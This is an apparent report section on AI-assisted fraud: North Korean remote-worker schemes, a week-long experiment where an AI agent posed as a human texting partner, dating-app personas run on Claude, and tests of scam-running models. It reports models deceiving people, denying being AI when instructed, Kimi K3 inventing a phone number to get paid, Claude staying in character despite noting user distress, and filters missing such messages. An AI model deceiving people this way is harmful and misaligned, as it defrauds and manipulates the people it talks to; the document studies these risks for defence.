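US court cases show more about the scheme's reach than about its use of AI. The table uses Microsoft's summary of the January 2025 indictment. Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms* and NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted* give the figures for two later cases, and the Justice Department (2026) announced the latest case.

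| Case | Period of the scheme | US employers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment, January 2025 | 2018–2024 | At least 64 | At least $866,255 earned from ten of them |
| Indictment, June 2025 | 2021–October 2024 | More than 100 | At least $3 million in costs to employers |
| Guilty pleas, November 2025 | Not stated | More than 136 | More than $2.2 million earned |
| Indictment, October 2026 | 2019–July 2025 | More than 70 | About $3 million earned |

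These cases cover only a small part of the scheme. The US Treasury estimates that the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. The total is uncertain. Fortune reported an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless earnings rose very quickly or the agencies counted different things.

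The October 2026 indictment, filed in Ohio, charges 14 people, including two Americans who allegedly hosted laptops. Prosecutors announced it alongside the Texas raids. The $3 million figure comes from the indictment, but *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) attributes it to the Texas farms. The department did not respond when asked whether the indictment and the raids were connected, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

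The Justice Department's summary of the indictment describes stolen and fabricated documents, hidden internet connections, remote-access software and American helpers. It does not mention AI, and the scheme began years before ChatGPT. A language model can't replace helpers who are arrested, but the workers can recruit others. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived.

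### Which checks have caught workers

Some of the best evidence is about checks made after hiring. Microsoft looks for "impossible travel", when one account signs in from two places too far apart for someone to have travelled between them in the time, most often a Western country and China or Russia. Software flags suspicious accounts, analysts review them, and Microsoft warns the employer about those it confirms. This method has found real North Korean workers, but Microsoft doesn't report how many it misses. Laptop farms are designed to defeat this check, so it probably catches workers mainly when they make mistakes.

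Other employers learn of the fraud from investigators. Pelker said in 2025 that the FBI had sent at least 200 notifications to victim companies. Laptops found in raids provide more leads. In the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026), R. Joseph Rothrock, head of the FBI's Dallas office, says each seized laptop may represent one company that hired a North Korean worker.

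Catching applicants before they start is harder. Nisos spotted Jo at that stage, but it is a security firm and knew what to look for. The FBI advises employers to compare résumés and contact details across applicants, and Microsoft tells them to look for profiles that closely resemble other people's. Both checks make sense because workers are known to reuse photographs and personas, but neither organization says how many workers the checks have stopped. Microsoft has also identified warning signs in recruiting software. One, listed in VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Jasper Sleet uses fake IT worker identities*, is repeated automated requests to Workday, a system employers use to handle applications.

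John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence group, says UK companies should insist on video or face-to-face interviews, according to The Week. Such interviews would expose an applicant who has nobody to stand in, but workers have paid accomplices to attend even in-person meetings. A more demanding check is to compare the person who passed the interview with the person who later does the job. Microsoft recommends keeping interview recordings, which would allow that comparison, and the FBI wants employers to keep verifying identity throughout employment.

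Microsoft also describes signs of a deepfake, such as lip movements slightly out of sync with speech or a face that distorts when something passes in front of it. It gives no example of an employer catching a North Korean worker from these signs.

The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that strict controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. An honest employee may use remote-desktop software or work odd hours. Blocking names on a list of known aliases can shut out qualified applicants and even the people whose identities the workers stole.

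## Whether a model can keep up the deception by itself

In the romance scams described so far, people did most of the long-term deceiving and AI helped them write. Gressel and colleagues knew of no gang that ran the whole trust-building stage without workers, so they tested whether a model could do that job. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted two partners on WhatsApp and believed both were human. One was an AI agent, a program that uses language models to pursue a goal without a person directing each step.

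### The seven-day experiment

The researchers recruited volunteers mainly from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Volunteers had to text with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a week-long plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading app in a real scam.

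Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's side of the conversation, and GPT-4o handled the summaries. A bare chatbot would have been easy to spot because it replies instantly, writes long, polished paragraphs, and never starts a conversation, so the researchers built software around the models. The software kept a summary of each day's chat for the agent to consult, made the timing and style of its messages more like a person's, and determined when it should break a long silence. The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time, but volunteers readily accepted the excuse that it was forgetful.

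At the end of the week, the volunteers rated both partners on standard trust questionnaires. The AI partner scored higher on every measure. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap in scores at least that large if volunteers trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | p-value |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
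| Felt connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.076 |
| Trust in an online setting | 0.085 |
| Overall trust (average of the other four) | 0.007 |

Two of the five results are not significant, and the overall score is not independent evidence because it averages the others. The result for emotional trust is the best supported. Unlike the result for felt connection, it would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four scales at once, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

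The volunteers also sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI partner and the rest to the human, which may explain much of the difference in trust. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs at the university, so they may have been less attentive than an agent that replied within minutes all day. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners had neither the experience nor the desperation of a compound worker, so the agent might not beat a practiced scammer.

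The experiment gives better evidence that a model can keep up a false identity for a week. Some volunteers had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers and believed his denial. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Choosing between two partners is also easier than judging one alone, and the volunteers may have noticed clues that they had no reason to take seriously at the time. If so, they might have detected the agent much sooner had they been warned at the start.

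### Did the trust lead to obedience?

The AI partner persuaded 10 of the 22 volunteers (46 percent) to install its app, while the human partner persuaded 4 (18 percent). Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate "significantly higher" but report no statistical test of the difference.

Because the same people received both requests, a suitable test considers only those who installed one app and not the other. If the partner made no difference, these people would be equally likely to have installed either app. The result depends on how many of the four people who complied with the human's request also complied with the AI's, which the researchers do not report.

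| Of the four who obeyed the human, how many also obeyed the AI | Obeyed only the AI | Obeyed only the human | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the first row, all six people who treated the partners differently favored the AI. The chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If even one of the four refused the AI, the difference is no longer significant. The first row is plausible, since some people will install almost anything a friendly contact suggests, but it can't be confirmed from the published figures.

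The two requests also differed. The AI partner recommended a productivity app that it had said two days earlier it was helping a friend with, while the human partner recommended a puzzle game under another pretext. Some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

Other features of the study probably raised compliance with both partners. Each partner had introduced itself as part of the study team, so volunteers had reason to think the app was safe. They had also agreed to daily contact, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew for lack of time or interest, and a scammer would have lost such people too. Counting all ten as refusals lowers the AI's rate from 46 to 31 percent and the human's to 13 percent. Most importantly, nobody was risking money, so the AI's 46 percent rate can't be used to estimate how many people would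 have paid.

### Thousands of AI personas on dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger, real-world case in which a China-based studio, labelled GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

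That works out at no more than about 94 messages per person on average, or fewer than seven a day. Some users must have chatted far more and others hardly at all. Anthropic does not report how long individual conversations lasted, so the case is better evidence that AI can be used on many people than that it can keep up a deception over a long conversation.

The studio still needed people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users back on social media to convince them that the app was authentic. These workers often didn't write their own messages, because another AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The AI personas had instructions to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and the studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

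Unlike a romance-baiting gang, the studio could earn a little from a conversation for as long as it lasted, because users bought coins to keep matching and sending messages. A persona only had to get the next reply. The studio lost almost nothing if a user lost interest after a day, whereas a romance-baiting gang may spend weeks on a target before asking for anything. The dating apps automated far more of the courtship than the receptionist chatbot in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, but they don't show that a model can lead someone to hand over their savings. Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent.

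### Will current models ask for the money?

Newer models will ask strangers for small sums. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61 percent, usually by the third turn.

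The models behaved very differently. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in most conversations it agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which made the scam harmless. In 16 conversations, Kimi K3 gave an invented phone number to a buyer who wanted proof of the seller's identity, and it got paid every time. Across the whole test, there were 133 conversations in which the model recognized a possible scam and still took the money.

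Squire warns that the simulated buyers were persuadable by design and that their payment rates don't carry over to real people. The sellers' instructions also never said that the furniture didn't exist, so they could reasonably be read as describing an honest, if pushy, seller. Inventing a phone number is harder to reconcile with that reading. The test shows that some current models will make up an identity to get paid, but it covered only chats of a few turns, with no relationship to maintain.

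### Asking whether the partner is an AI

One possible safeguard is for models to admit they are AIs when asked. Gressel and colleagues gave their persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and told them not to reveal that they were AIs. They then sent each model five messages, 20 times each, that asked or urged it to say whether it was an AI or a bot. No model admitted it in any of the 300 answers.

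Those models are now old, and some later ones admit to being AI more often by default. The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (2026) put direct questions written by real people to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a customer service agent. Without instructions about disclosure, the models admitted to being AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, with GPT-4o at 13 percent and GPT-5.1 at 86 percent. Rates were lower in scenarios involving deception than in customer service.

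However, a scammer can write the model's instructions. When the researchers told the best-performing text and speech models never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90 percent when it had no role to play to under 5 percent. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern and proposed training disclosure into the model so that whoever deploys it can't easily remove it.

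A persona can have a similar effect even without an instruction to hide being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) covers 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When asked about their knowledge and expertise, the models disclosed being AI in over 99 percent of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2 percent when playing a professional. One of the personas was a financial advisor, a role that suits an investment scam.

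Disclosure also helps only people who ask. For *RealityTest*, 784 people wrote or recorded what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and only 31 percent of their responses asked directly. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because people didn't want to offend a real match, while requests for proof, such as a video call, were more common. The dating-app studio had hired people to meet such requests.

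### Why filters miss friendly messages

Content filters, which don't depend on the target's suspicion, did no better. Gressel and colleagues tested three on 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues that covered the contact and trust-building stages. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 18.8 percent of the dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2 percent and Google's Perspective API flagged 1.6 percent. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. For example, one filter had classed a teasing compliment as harassment.

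Llama Guard's failure is the most informative because the filter can recognize some frauds. It caught 97.6 percent of synthetic tax scams and 75.6 percent of e-commerce scams. The other two filters caught none of either kind, which is unsurprising because their makers designed them mainly to find abusive language.

A tax scam contains threats and demands for money, but a romance-baiting message may only ask whether the target has eaten, which a real friend could also ask. The message is harmful because the persona is invented and someone plans to steal from the target, and neither fact appears in the text. The synthetic dialogues also ended before anyone asked for money, so a filter had very little to detect.

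Anthropic saw the same problem in real traffic. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". But in a few of the conversations that investigators sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character.

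Models are more resistant when someone asks them for help with fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, asked 14 models for help with romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft. In 88.5 percent of cases the model refused, did not respond or gave only generic information. Models helped more when the same requests were worded to sound innocent. But a gang that already knows how to run a scam only needs help chatting with victims, and a model can do that even if no request mentions fraud.

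### Detection over whole conversations

If each message looks innocent, a detector has to follow the conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary and looks for signs such as an inconsistent identity or pressure to move to another app. It flagged all 83 chats in a collection of real romance frauds, but caught only 7.1 percent when it judged each message alone. The full system typically raised its first flag at turn 6, in chats with a median length of 469 turns.

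This is much better than the filters did, but the collection contained no innocent chats, so a detector that flagged every stranger would also have scored 83 out of 83. In separate tests, the detector raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of a set made up mostly of everyday dialogue, and on 6.6 percent (5 out of 76) of innocent chats that begin the way scams do, such as with a genuine wrong number.

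Even a false-alarm rate of 6.6 percent could produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 new chats with strangers are scams and the detector catches all ten. It would also flag about 65 of the 990 innocent chats, so only about 13 percent of its warnings would be right, and people might soon learn to ignore them.

Adnan and colleagues also tested 17 romance-baiting chats and missed one, which read like a conversation between acquaintances and never reached an investment or a payment. The early weeks of a patient scam could look the same, but most of the 17 chats were far too short to test this.

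Recognizing a scam is also different from knowing when the danger is greatest. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organization. It tested whether models could tell, turn by turn, when the scammer was about to move to the final stage, such as a request for payment. Language models without special training did substantially worse than classifiers trained on the task. The reconstructions rely on what victims chose to report, so they probably leave out much of the small talk that makes real cases hard.

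Someone also has to run the detector. Romance baiters move their targets to encrypted apps, where a detector would probably have to run on the target's phone. A dating company could monitor chats on its own service, but in the GTG-15001 case the company was running the deception.

### Investigating accounts instead of messages

AI companies have had more success looking at who is using their models. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including many throwaway organizations and accounts held by employees. Most of the accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude, which Anthropic can often catch with general checks for account abuse, whatever the messages contain. It also shared its findings with the other AI labs whose models the studio had used, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews. OpenAI's romance-scam investigations also ended in bans, in one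 case after a tip from WhatsApp.

A network can get past every message filter and still lose its accounts, because investigators can connect accounts, payments and apps that look unrelated from inside a chat. But this takes time, and the studio's personas had already reached at least 25,000 people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the apps shut down or switched to another model. Account bans also can't stop a gang from running an open-weight model on its own computers. Kimi K3, the only model in Squire's test that reliably got all four types of buyer to pay, is open-weight.
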